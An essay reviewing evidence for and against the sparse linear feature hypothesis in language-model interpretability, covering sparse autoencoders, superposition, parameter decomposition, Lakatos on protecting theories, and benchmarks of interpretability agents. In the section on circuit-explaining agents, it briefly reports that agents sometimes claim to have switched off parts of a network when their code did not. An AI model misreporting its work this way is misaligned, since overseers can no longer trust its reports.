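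Small reading errors also accumulate in a network with many such layers. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate computation with layers that push noisy values back towards clean ones. If language models do something similar, they should treat the directions they use for computation differently from other directions. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies this idea to the question of whether SAE latents belong to the model or only to the data. It gives the example of a model trained on text without Wikipedia. An SAE trained on that model's activations for Wikipedia articles would probably learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation style, although training never rewarded the model for reserving a direction for it.

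The essay proposes a test in which a researcher receives five real latents and five made-up directions with similar properties, and has to use the model's weights, and perhaps a single prompt, to work out which are real. Repeated failure would be evidence that the network does not compute with those latents. Such failure would be evidence against the hypothesis only if the same procedure could pick out the directions that a network with planted features uses.

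It is less clear whether ordinary training produces computation in superposition than whether such computation is possible. In 2025, Braun and colleagues proposed a small example, a 50-neuron network that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. It made smaller errors than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons.

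Bhagat and colleagues later found a simpler explanation. A fixed random embedding in the set-up mixed the features slightly, which Shi and colleagues summarise by saying that the network was in effect learning

$$y = \text{ReLU}(f) + Mf,$$

where $f$ lists the feature values and $M$ is a matrix of small random mixing terms. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing, even if they started from a network that already had it. The example was therefore probably not computing in superposition. The "probably" is warranted, since the curves come from single runs and the researchers didn't fully explain how the network exploits the mixing.

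In 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim produced a cleaner example by changing the training loss. With the mixing removed, a network trained on squared error handled half the features and dropped the rest. When they used the fourth power of the error instead, which penalises large errors much more heavily, the network spread its 50 neurons over all 100 features. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. When they moved one feature's pattern of activity to another feature's neurons, the output moved to that other feature in every pair they tried. This is good evidence that a trained network can compute in superposition, although its outputs were about a fifth too small and nobody trains language models on this loss.

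Probes can't show whether larger models compute with the features they store. Hänni and colleagues also proved that suitable random networks with a single layer make the AND of every pair of features linearly readable, with an error that shrinks as the layer gets wider. A probe that detects "French and about cooking" in a language model's activations may therefore be detecting a by-product of random mixing. The edits to circles and character counts are stronger evidence because they changed what the models did, but they covered only a handful of features. Shi and colleagues reserve the top level of their scale of evidence for explanations that predict the effects of interventions they were not fitted to. No dictionary for a large language model has met that standard for more than selected mechanisms.

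### What a counterexample would look like

Lewis Smith also proposed that strong evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis would be a structure in the network that clearly serves an algorithmic function but does not fit the description in terms of features. The small recurrent networks that store position by magnitude come closest to meeting this criterion, though the angles between their token vectors have not yet been measured.

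The hypothesis allows non-linear steps as long as they start and end with features, so the MLP layers in a transformer are not counterexamples merely because they are non-linear. For example, the AND of two features is non-linear, but its inputs and output can all be directions. In the picture behind SAEs, an MLP mostly turns features into other features, and the rest of what it does behaves like noise.

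The non-linear steps must be limited, just as non-linear alignment maps must. Any computation on activations is some complicated function of their coordinates, and each coordinate is a direction, so without a limit any computation would count as a computation on directions. Smith's criterion therefore depends on whether features give a *useful* description, one that is shorter or predicts more than a rival description of the same mechanism. Claude's line-break mechanism is a difficult case because latents and a curve both describe it correctly, and the curve is better only because it is simpler.

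Smith also argued that a network may know things without storing them as features, an idea he took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called such knowledge tacit. A chess player probably has some internal picture of the board, but choosing a move on that picture is the same problem as choosing one on the real board. If the player had to consult a further representation to use each piece of knowledge, the explanation would never end. At some point, a mechanism must act according to a rule without consulting a representation of it. A network could move knights correctly because of how its circuits work, with no feature for "knights move in an L".

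Smith's clearest example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. It might prefer one move to another because a search 200 moves deep gave better results. The preference has to appear somewhere in the system, but the reasons for it may exist only in the search as a whole. The example is an analogy for language models, since AlphaZero's search is a separate program from its network. Smith would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights.

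Tacit knowledge would undermine Olah's argument that Claude must have undiscovered features for small coffee shops, since a model might recall a fact without a dedicated direction for it. The hypothesis could still be right about the format of activations, because they might be sparse sums of features at every layer while the weights that transform them store some of the knowledge.

The idea that a network can follow a rule without representing it is hard to test by itself. If a researcher finds no feature for a rule, the network's knowledge of it may be tacit, or the dictionary may be poor, and the planted-feature experiments showed that poor dictionaries are common. A convincing case would have to show how the weights carry out the rule and that no intermediate activation represents it. Smith later wrote that he had been too cautious and should have called the strong hypothesis wrong, though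 he based this mainly on the regress argument and not on a new experiment.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition offers a rival to features as units by dividing a network's weights into components that each carry out part of the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced one version, stochastic parameter decomposition, in 2025, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) develops the approach for language models.

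Storing each component as a full copy of the network's weights would take too much memory, so the method first splits each weight matrix into simple pieces called subcomponents:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad Wx = \sum_c (v_c \cdot x)\, u_c .$$

Each subcomponent measures the activation along one direction, $v_c$, and writes the result along another, $u_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than independent directions. The matrix can be split into subcomponents in many ways, and the method looks for pieces with similar effects on later computation. It then groups subcomponents, possibly from several matrices, into larger components.

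Under this approach, a direction that appears in the activations but has no effect on later computation should not get its own component. This addresses the worry that SAEs find features of the data rather than of the model. A rule that a network follows could also be a component, even if no activation represents it. A rotation, such as the one that Claude's attention heads use to compare character counts, could be a single group of subcomponents instead of many interactions between latents.

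Finding interpretable components in the weights would not by itself refute the sparse linear feature hypothesis. Every subcomponent reads the activation along a direction, and those directions could turn out to be the same as the entries of a good dictionary. In that case, parameter decomposition would support the hypothesis and also explain what the network does with each feature.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026), which uses a related method, comes closest so far to a direct comparison. The method rewrites weight matrices as small units with few incoming and outgoing connections, then looks for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task. On GPT-2 and Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters, the paper reports a better trade-off between circuit size and quality than learned sparse replacements, which are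 networks trained to imitate parts of the original model with sparse units. One variant of the method uses only the model's weights, without any data.

This supports using weight-based units in practice, but it is weak evidence against sparse features. A replacement network can do worse because its training went badly, just as SAEs can miss features that exist, whereas a decomposition of the original weights has less to learn. A small circuit also may not match how the network divides its own computation.

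A more informative comparison would fit weight components and latents to the same model and give each set the same total description length, since one weight component may be much more complicated than one latent. Researchers would then use each set to predict the effects of interventions not used in the fitting, across many mechanisms chosen beforehand. They would also run the comparison on small networks with known mechanisms, some built from sparse features and some not, to check that neither method wins regardless of how the network works.

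Parameter decomposition would outperform dictionaries if its components predicted the new interventions better and the gap persisted as dictionaries gained more latents and training data. This result would count against the sparse linear feature hypothesis only if the directions that the winning components read also could not be described well as small sets of sparse features, including the multidimensional features that Olah's revised definition allows. The mechanisms would then meet Smith's criterion, because their function would be clear and their description in terms of features would be measurably worse.

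## Auxiliary assumptions that protect the hypothesis

In all six cases, defenders of the sparse linear feature hypothesis can explain the awkward result without giving up the hypothesis. When SAEs missed planted features, the SAEs were at fault, because the hypothesis was true by construction. When dictionaries differed from one another or left variance unexplained, defenders again blamed the dictionaries, but for real networks nobody knows whether they were right. The circular features led Olah to change the hypothesis. To account for recurrent networks that store position by magnitude, defenders can restrict the hypothesis to larger networks. If researchers can't tell what a network computes with, defenders can say that the features exist but mean nothing to people.

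As Duhem's problem shows, logic permits all of these moves. Whether a particular move is reasonable depends on whether anyone can test it separately.

### Eight replies and how to test them

Many tests of the hypothesis assume part of it. Shi and colleagues point out that researchers who look for superposition in a trained network don't know its features, so they must first hypothesize how properties of the input relate to activations. They usually assume the linear representation hypothesis. The tests in the table rely instead on labelled text, the model's behaviour, artificial data and the effects of edits.

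| Reply | Case | Test | Result that would rule the reply out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dictionary was too small | General "parent" latents vanished from medium-sized dictionaries (Peng and colleagues) | Widen the dictionary, with the data and the limit on active latents fixed | The parents stay missing at every width |
| The sparsity was wrong | Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary had clusters of similar latents (Peng and colleagues) | Retrain with a range of limits chosen beforehand | The clusters remain at every limit |
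| Training missed the optimum | SAEs missed most planted features (Korznikov and colleagues) | Compare the SAE's loss with the loss of the true dictionary | The SAE's loss is as low or lower |
| The data were unsuitable | SAEs trained on web text were bad at editing names in GPT-2 (Makelov and colleagues) | Retrain on text in which the missed property varies often and independently | The SAE still misses it, though a direction built from labels can edit it |
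| The feature is multidimensional | Days of the week lie on a circle (Engels and colleagues) | Fit a subspace of fixed size to some values and predict activations for values in between | The predictions are no better than those from separate directions |
| The missing features are rare | SAEs leave part of each activation unexplained (Olah) | Build a direction from half the texts on a rare subject that the model knows, and try it on the SAE's error for the other half | It reduces the error no more than directions from random groups of texts |
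| The counterexample network is unrepresentative | Small GRUs store position by magnitude (Csordás and colleagues) | Repeat the edits on pretrained language models | Rescaled token vectors work where edits on subspaces fail |
| The features exist, but humans cannot interpret them | Automatic descriptions missed the role of counting latents in open models | Ignore the labels and use the latents to predict the effects of new edits | The predictions are no better than with random directions |

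Several replies may apply to the same failure. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, recommends changing only the suspected cause. Peng and colleagues' experiment on lost parents shows why, because the limit on active latents changed along with the dictionary's size, and the limit probably caused the loss.

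The third reply is easiest to test on planted features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a "perfect oracle" for SynthSAEBench, a dictionary made of 4,096 of the true features with an encoder that returns their exact strengths. The oracle is meant to check whether benchmarks score the right dictionary highest, but it could also show whether an SAE failed because of bad training or a bad objective. Better training might help if the SAE has a higher loss than the oracle, but it can't if the SAE's loss is equal or lower, because then the loss does not favour the true features.

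In the planted data of Korznikov and colleagues, the true dictionary with the right strengths would explain nearly all the variance, far more than most of the SAEs did. So a much better solution existed, though an encoder may not be able to reach it in a single step. The true dictionary of a real network is unknown, but researchers could start training from a dictionary built with labels, such as the one for names in GPT-2, and see whether its directions change substantially.

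The last test in the table depends on clean edits. If researchers edit a latent and then replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, they also delete the SAE's error, and the two effects mix. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change in the latents. If $D$ is the dictionary and the edit changes the latents from $z$ to $z'$, the new activation is

$$x' = x + D(z' - z).$$

Even a clean edit can be misleading about how the model normally computes. The survey describes a 2024 example in which Makelov and colleagues built a direction from two parts. One part tracked a concept but had no effect on the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. Editing along this direction changed the model's answer through a pathway the model did not otherwise use. A latent should therefore also predict what the unedited model does.

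### Lakatos on good and bad repairs

The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists are often right to protect a theory from failed predictions. In a radio talk, *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), he described a research programme as a "hard core" of central claims surrounded by a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses. When a planet strays from its predicted path, for example, a Newtonian keeps the law of gravitation and may instead suspect that the atmosphere has bent the planet's light, or propose an unknown planet and calculate its position, mass and velocity.

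That calculation makes the repair respectable because astronomers can use it to work out where to look. Lakatos called a programme progressive if its theories lead to the discovery of new facts, and degenerating if its supporters invent theories only to fit facts they already know. His example of a degenerating programme was Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the working class would become poorer, and after living standards rose instead, they explained the rise with a theory of imperialism.

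The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* calls a revision theoretically progressive if it predicts something the previous version did not, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. A prediction is novel only if neither rival theories nor common knowledge already lead to it.

Newton's theory could not explain a shift in Mercury's orbit unless another large body was disturbing it. Astronomers found no such body, and Einstein's theory eventually explained the shift. Even a reasonable proposal of an unknown body can therefore hide a real fault in a theory, although the same kind of repair can succeed in other cases.

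### Three verdicts

Replying that missing features are rare is much like proposing an unknown planet to explain an unexpected orbit. In Anthropic's July 2024 updates, Olah cited Claude's knowledge of San Francisco as independent evidence for this reply, but he also warned that researchers might never find the rarest features. A defender who relies on that possibility can explain away any failed search.

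To make the reply progressive, a defender would have to say where a missing feature should be. Suppose Claude knows a particular café. The defender could build a direction from some texts about the café, as Makelov and colleagues did for names, and predict that this direction accounts for part of the SAE's error on other texts about it. Adding the direction should also make Claude more likely to mention the café.

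The existing evidence is weaker, and so far the appeal to rare features has mostly explained the failure after the fact. SAEs trained only on clinical text left less error, but almost any method does better on a narrower range of data, so this result does not confirm a novel prediction in Lakatos's sense. The apparent floor in the error on Gemma is also evidence against rarity as the whole explanation.

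Blaming an SAE's failure on its sparsity setting can be reasonable, because the wrong setting can ruin an SAE even when the hypothesis is true. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that, in a synthetic experiment by Chen and colleagues, a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of 128 planted features with 20 active latents, but only 23.4% with 50.

In that experiment the SAE had too many active latents, while Peng and colleagues argue that the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had too few. A defender who can choose either explanation after seeing the result can explain almost any failure. Peng and colleagues avoid this by predicting what a higher limit will do to the Golden Gate Bridge cluster. This makes their version theoretically progressive, but it will become empirically progressive only if a test confirms the prediction.

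The multidimensional revision has the best record of the three. Olah suggested that a model placing "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would be evidence for one continuous feature. Engels and colleagues found in-between positions of this kind in Mistral, which a theory of seven unrelated directions did not predict. Mistral also passed a partial test of the scaling rule.

So this revision is theoretically progressive and has some empirical success, but that success isn't evidence for the sparse linear hypothesis alone. *Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (2025) also predicts multidimensional features, using a model in which a network's features reflect the geometry of its data. In that model, some features are not sparse, so testing for sparsity would better distinguish the two theories. The revision would stop being progressive if defenders added dimensions whenever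 a feature failed to fit.

### How long to protect a young theory

Defenders of the hypothesis have a good historical argument for patience. If the Earth moves around the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly against distant ones over the year. Copernicus published his theory in 1543, but astronomers could not detect this shift until 1838. His defenders had been right that the effect was too small for their instruments. Lakatos thought critics should treat new research programmes leniently because they may need decades to succeed, and researchers have trained SAEs on language models only since about 2023.

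Olah argued in the Anthropic updates that imperfect theories can still be productive, and SAEs are a good example. Researchers found both the circles and Claude's character-counting curve by using SAE latents that each have a single direction. If they had abandoned SAEs after the first failures, they might not have discovered that some features need more than one dimension.

*Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (2024) notes, however, that Lakatos's approach sets no deadline for a programme to make empirical progress, so lenience could continue indefinitely. Researchers can lose confidence in sparse features before parameter decomposition, or any other rival, has proved itself. Lakatos did say that there is no refutation without a better theory, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy casts doubt on whether he wanted scientists to keep every failing programme until a better one succeeded,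 since he seemed willing to give up Marxism without a replacement.

The more serious criticism is that "feature" is too vague a word for any result to refute the hypothesis. Olah defended changing definitions by citing Lakatos's book *Proofs and Refutations*, but the book also shows how such changes can leave a claim with no content. It discusses Euler's formula for solids with flat faces: corners − edges + faces = 2. For a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hole sealed inside it, the total is 4. A mathematician can save the formula by excluding solids with holes, then excluding each further exception, until the formula applies to exactly those solids for which it is true.

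If researchers count only the linear parts of a network as features, then all features are linear, whatever the network does. Smith said that people commonly rescue the hypothesis by making the definition of "feature" vaguer. He thought one virtue of the strong version was that evidence could count against it, but that researchers had often left it vague.

In a later review of his 2024 essay, Smith wrote that "the strong feature hypothesis is wrong" would have been a better title than the original, which used "could be" instead of "is." By then he thought his regress argument refuted any version of the hypothesis in which every feature has a meaning people can understand.

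Smith found another version more defensible, in which directions are the model's main internal format whether or not people can interpret them. He was still sceptical of this version, and thought SAEs were useful mainly for exploring a model, not for finding its true variables.

Dropping the requirement that features be interpretable makes the hypothesis harder to refute in one way, because a latent without a clear label no longer counts against it. But it also removes the need for the last reply in the table and shifts the focus to what the directions do. The practical drawback is that researchers could not check each direction for danger if nobody could interpret them, even with a complete list.

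### Why approximation is the hardest reply to exclude

A defender can always say that activations are approximately sparse sums of features. This is reasonable in principle, since most useful scientific theories are approximations. But a large enough dictionary approximates any activations well, so enlarging the dictionary reduces the error whether or not the features exist. Better telescopes, by contrast, could show the stars appearing to shift only if the Earth moved.

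How much variance a dictionary can capture depends heavily on the limits on its size and on the number of active latents. Suppose activations have no structure and vary equally in every direction of a space with 3,584 dimensions, the number in Gemma 2 9B. A dictionary with a million latents, of which 60 may be active, offers about $10^{278}$ possible sets of 60. Each set spans a subspace of at most 60 dimensions. On average, such a subspace captures only 1.7% of an activation's variance, and the chance that it captures much more is tiny. But the dictionary can use the best of the $10^{278}$ subspaces for each activation, so it can capture more than this average.

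The table gives an upper limit on the share of variance that any dictionary of a given size could explain, however well it is trained.

| Latents | At most 60 active | At most 240 active |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 25% | 62% |
| 1 million | 35% | 80% |
| 1 billion | 49% | 92% |

In Engels and colleagues' study, an SAE with a million latents explained 78% of the variance in Gemma's activations with about 60 latents active. This is more than twice the limit for structureless activations, so Gemma's activations have structure. If the SAE had needed 240 active latents to reach 78%, this comparison could not have shown any structure.

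Even the real result doesn't show that the structure consists of sparse features, because activations that vary mostly along a few hundred dense directions could also exceed 35%. A fairer control would use random activations with the same variances and correlations as the real ones.

The permitted error matters as much as the number of latents. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) counts a feature as linearly recoverable if a linear decoder reaches $R^2 \ge 1 - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. Claude's character count had an $R^2$ of 0.985, so it passes with a tolerance of 0.02 and fails with 0.01.

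Researchers also have to decide whether to limit the average error or the maximum error. The definition in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) requires the error to stay below $\varepsilon$ on every input. A dictionary that lacks a feature found in one token in a million can have a very low average error and still fail this test.

A test has to limit the number of latents, the number active at once and the error together. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* shows that the number of features, the number active at once, the arrangement of their directions and the precision with which later layers can read them all constrain one another. If a test limits only the number of latents, a defender of the hypothesis can reduce the error by allowing more latents to be active, as in the example from Llama 3.1 8B.

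One way to account for both dictionary size and the number of active latents is to measure how many bits a dictionary needs to describe an activation. Specifying which 60 of a million latents are active takes about 920 bits, and specifying 240 takes about 3,200, not counting the bits needed for their strengths. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) argues for comparisons of this kind and considers it a warning sign when researchers enlarge a dictionary or add active latents without a clear reason.

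Ayonrinde and Jaburi prefer explanations that are "hard to vary", an idea they take from the physicist David Deutsch. They score an explanation by its accuracy minus its complexity,

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E),$$

and call the explanation $E$ hard to vary if no small change would increase this score. An extra latent then has to improve accuracy enough to pay for itself. This does not ensure that the network uses the latent, which they regard as an open problem.

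There may also be a theoretical limit on size. Adler and Shavit show that the number of features a layer can compute grows at most roughly with the square of its width $d$. For Gemma 2 9B, $d^2$ is about 13 million, though the real limit could differ considerably because this figure ignores constants and slowly growing factors. A defender who needs a billion latents should still explain whether the network computes with all of them or merely stores most of them.

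Researchers must choose the limits before the test because otherwise they can move them just far enough to turn a failure into a success. For one layer, a defender might predict that a dictionary with 10 million latents, at most 100 of them active, will leave less than 10% of the variance unexplained. The defender should also predict how much better the dictionary will do on real activations than on random ones with the same variances and correlations. If the prediction fails despite adequate data and training, the original claim is refuted. The defender can then propose 150 active latents, but that is a new claim that needs a new test.

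## What evidence automated research would have to produce

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, repeatedly choosing a step, running code or another tool, and reading the result. Agents could train hundreds of dictionaries and make thousands of edits to activations, which is more than human researchers have time for. The argument is that if sparse features are the wrong units for describing a network, agents will find the failures sooner.

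Chenhao Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls interpretability "a dream problem for research agents" because the experiments need only a model and some computing power, and researchers can check many claims by changing the model and watching what happens. *Prospects for Alignment Automation* predicts that AI systems about as good as a leading lab's research scientists will develop new interpretability methods by training against practical measures of success. These methods may look nothing like today's, so sparse features would remain in use only if they worked.

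One objection to relying on agents for this evidence is that they usually study units chosen by the people who set the task. An agent that searches a dictionary for the latent that represents Portuguese is not testing whether the network computes with sparse features. Much current work improves explanations of latents. *Automating Interpretability with Agents* checked automatic explanations of 50 latents from a Gemma 2 model and found that 38% failed. Some were too broad, and others described the input when the latent was related to the model's next output. Agents could correct all of these explanations without testing the hypothesis any further.

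### Why a thousand failures may prove little

Suppose agents run a test $n$ times and it fails every time. All the runs depend on the same auxiliary assumption, for example that the training method can find the right dictionary. Let $a$ be the probability that this assumption is true. If the assumption and the hypothesis are both true, each run succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If either is false, every run fails.

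When the hypothesis is false, $n$ failures are certain. When it is true, they can happen in two ways: the assumption is false, or it holds and all $n$ runs were unlucky. The evidence against the hypothesis is the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\frac{P(n \text{ failures} \mid \neg H)}{P(n \text{ failures} \mid H)} = \frac{1}{(1-a) + a \cdot 0.1^{\,n}} .$$

| Failed runs | Evidence against, $a = 0.5$ | Evidence against, $a = 0.95$ |
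|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 6.9 to 1 |
| 2 | 1.98 to 1 | 16.8 to 1 |
| 3 | 2.0 to 1 | 19.6 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 2 to 1 | 20 to 1 |

The ratio cannot exceed $1/(1-a)$, however many runs fail. Researchers can soon rule out bad luck by repeating the runs, but they can't tell from the failures alone whether the hypothesis or the assumption is wrong. With $a = 0.5$, a researcher who began with 50% confidence in the hypothesis should still have 33% confidence after a thousand failures.

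Testing the assumption is a much better use of time than repeating the run. If a control experiment always passes when the assumption holds and passes one time in twenty when it doesn't, a pass raises $a$ from 0.5 to about 0.95. That pass and one failed run together give odds of about 7 to 1 against the hypothesis, compared with 2 to 1 for a thousand failed runs without the control.

Varying the assumption also helps. If ten runs each depended on a different assumption, and each assumption had an independent 50% chance of holding, ten failures would give

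$$\frac{1}{(1 - 0.5 \times 0.9)^{10}} \approx 395 \text{ to } 1 .$$

Agents will rarely be this independent, because they tend to use the same few language models, the same published literature and the same software. If ten agents all load the same public dictionary, their results are closer to one run repeated ten times than to ten independent runs.

The calculation also assumes that a test never succeeds when the hypothesis is false. Some tests can, such as a test of explained variance with a large enough dictionary. Failures on such a test are weaker evidence against the hypothesis than the table shows, and successes are weak evidence for it without a control.

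### What agents can do with a dictionary

Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, tested ten agents on the kind of search described above. Each agent received a concept, such as "cat" or "tax filing", and a fixed SAE with 131,072 latents on one layer of Gemma 2 9B. It could write test texts and see which latents fired on them, and then had to submit the one latent that best represented the concept. Each agent tried each of the 20 concepts three times.

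The researchers compared the submitted latents with latents that experts had chosen, and scored them in three ways. The rank score measures how strongly the latent fires on texts about the concept, compared with the rest of the dictionary. The expert's latent gets 100 by definition. The selectivity score measures how well the latent separates those texts from similar ones, with 0 for chance and 100 for perfect separation. The steering score measures how much further adding the latent's direction pushes the model's answers towards the concept than adding a random direction does.

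| Choice of latent | Rank | Selectivity | Steering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The agents often designed good experiments. Claude Opus 5 found a latent that fired on sentences about cats, tested it on "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter", and rejected it because it fired on those too. But agents also misread their own measurements. In one search for a Portuguese latent, the same model wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then submitted a latent that had fired more strongly on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2, looking for a latent for clinical symptoms, measured an activation of 70 on a medical history that contained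 no symptoms and dismissed it as negligible.

None of these results could have counted against the hypothesis, because every task presupposes that one latent in this dictionary is correct and an agent can't answer that none is. A low score is therefore evidence about the agent's ability. If the experts had also failed on some concept, that would have been evidence against the dictionary, not the hypothesis.

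*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents InterpAgent, a system that can report that a latent has no single meaning. InterpAgent proposes several descriptions of a latent. For each description, it writes 12 texts that should activate the latent and 12 that shouldn't, and it revises the descriptions for up to four rounds. An earlier label had linked one latent to knowledge of technology, but InterpAgent described it as a response to informal French. For another latent, descriptions about computer code and about medical research did equally well, so the system flagged it as having several meanings.

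A revised description beat the original for 64% of latents when GPT-4o mini did the revising, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original was compared with four revisions, so a revision would come first 80% of the time even if all five descriptions were equally good. Comparing the original with only the final revision would be fairer.

A flag from InterpAgent could be evidence against a latent, and a large share of flagged latents would be evidence against the dictionary, but barely against the hypothesis that the network computes with sparse linear features. Good explanations are equally weak evidence for the hypothesis. According to *Multi-shot AutoInterp*, some latents may have seemed uninterpretable only because earlier methods had one attempt at explaining them. If agents can explain these latents after several attempts, that removes an objection to the dictionary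 but doesn't show that the network uses the dictionary's latents.

It is unclear whether agents gain much from looking inside a model. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, gave interpretability agents no clear advantage. Agents can also investigate a model through its behaviour alone. If an agent predicts a model's behaviour equally well with and without a dictionary, its success is not evidence for the dictionary's units, so any serious test should include this comparison.

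### Agents that explain circuits

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent the components of six circuits that human researchers had already explained, and asked it to work out what each component did. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, ran its own experiments and made 6,382 tool calls in total. Its explanations often matched the published ones, but the same language model did about as well when it only read a fixed set of results and answered once.

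One reason to distrust the match is that Claude already knew at least one of the answers. It could list the attention heads in GPT-2's name-completion circuit and their roles without running any experiment. When the researchers mixed scrambled values into its experimental results, its accuracy on that circuit fell substantially only when more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled. The fall shows that Claude was not working from memory alone, but memory may have helped it at lower levels of noise.

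Published answers can also be wrong. Earlier work had labelled one head in Pythia 160M a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support the label. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Grading the agent on agreement with the literature would therefore have penalized it for a correct result.

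Explanations of attention heads can also be scored without a published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. When this score was tried, groups of heads that experts had identified did much better than random groups, and the agent's groups fell in between. A failed swap is evidence against a proposed grouping of heads but not against sparse features, because the test doesn't measure what the heads read and write. Explanations based on sparse features could also be graded by the model's own behaviour, though, using a different test.

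*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) dealt with memorisation differently, using 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, such as counting or sorting tokens. The best agent chose the right label from five options for 79% of the components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common label. The stronger models usually formed sensible hypotheses but tested them badly. Only 52% of GPT-5.4's code ran without an error.

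Because these networks have known answers, researchers can use them to test an agent before trusting its conclusions about a real model. But the agents were given the components, so their failures had no bearing on whether sparse features were the right units. Chenhao Tan also reports that agents sometimes claim to have switched off parts of a network when their code did not, an error that a score on the final answer can hide. His group is building a second agent to check the first, but he acknowledges that nobody knows how to evaluate the checker.

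### Agents that choose their own hypotheses

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with more freedom. Given a topic, the system proposes a hypothesis, runs the experiments, checks the results and revises. It draws on a database of 13,000 studies of how AI models work and on a library of 32 analysis methods. When reproducing 16 papers, it executed the experiments more reliably than Claude Code or an earlier automated scientist.

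In one case study, Mechanist investigated how models handle beliefs that differ from the facts. If a text says that James believes the World Cup final is in Los Angeles, a model may answer Los Angeles even when asked where the final really is. In Pythia 1B, switching off one attention head cut the model's accuracy at reporting James's belief from 86% to 34%, with almost no effect on its general performance. Switching off three other heads cut its accuracy at reporting the real location from 78% to 21%, while its accuracy at reporting James's belief rose to 100%.

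Switching off whole attention heads gave good evidence about which heads matter, but it didn't show whether those heads read and write a few sparse features. The experiment could have counted against a claim about particular heads, but not against the hypothesis that the network computes with sparse linear features.

Mechanist could test the choice of units, since it can change methods and check whether a conclusion survives. Two parts of its design make this harder. It draws its ideas from the literature, much of which assumes linear features without testing them. It also revises a hypothesis that fails its checks and tries again until the result passes or the budget runs out. If a false claim has a 5% chance of passing and the system makes up to ten independent attempts, the claim will pass about 40% of the time, so readers need to see the failed attempts too.

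*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest example of agents looking for failures. Earlier researchers had identified "reasoning" latents as those that fire more on step-by-step solutions than on ordinary text. Ma and colleagues selected the top 100 such latents in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each latent, they took a few of the words that activate it most strongly, such as "wait" or "therefore", and inserted them into text without reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the latents, depending on the combination.

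For each latent that passed earlier testing, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what the latent detected and then looked for counterexamples. Over up to ten rounds, it wrote texts that contained no reasoning but should activate the latent, and paraphrased real reasoning so that the latent would stay inactive. None of the 248 latents tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning latent. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

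Ma and colleagues also explain mathematically why an SAE might prefer such phrases. They model an activation during reasoning as

$$h = s\,v_1 + b\,g ,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a stable verbal cue and $g$ is variation of typical length one, spread over many other directions. A sparsity penalty of strength $\lambda$ removes every coefficient smaller than $\lambda/2$. Take $s = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.4$ and 100 other directions. The cue has a coefficient of 1 and survives as 0.8. The variation has coefficients of about 0.1 each, mostly below the cutoff of 0.2, so the SAE keeps at most about 5% of its squared length.

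In this model, reasoning is dense, with a hundred directions active at once. Real reasoning would be an exception to the sparse format if it had this form, but the experiments don't show that it does. Ma and colleagues say that information about reasoning could be spread over many latents or stored non-linearly. Their results count against the interpretation of particular latents and against the method that selected them.

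The ceiling in the calculation applies to the 248 failures because they all depend on the assumption that a feature for reasoning, if one exists, would appear as a single latent that this contrast selects. If that assumption has even odds of being true, the failures together are evidence of at most 2 to 1 against such a feature. Attacking latents with undisputed meanings in the same way would help by showing how many good latents survive ten rounds.

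### What a discriminating test needs

Agents could contribute much more if researchers used them to study the choice of units. The researchers would have to define what counts as a feature, as well as fix a prediction and its limits beforehand. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* suggests that networks may have "value-coding" features, where the position along a direction represents a quantity such as a city's longitude. Doubling the value then means a different place, not a stronger presence of the same feature. Researchers should decide before the test whether such a case breaks the scaling rule.

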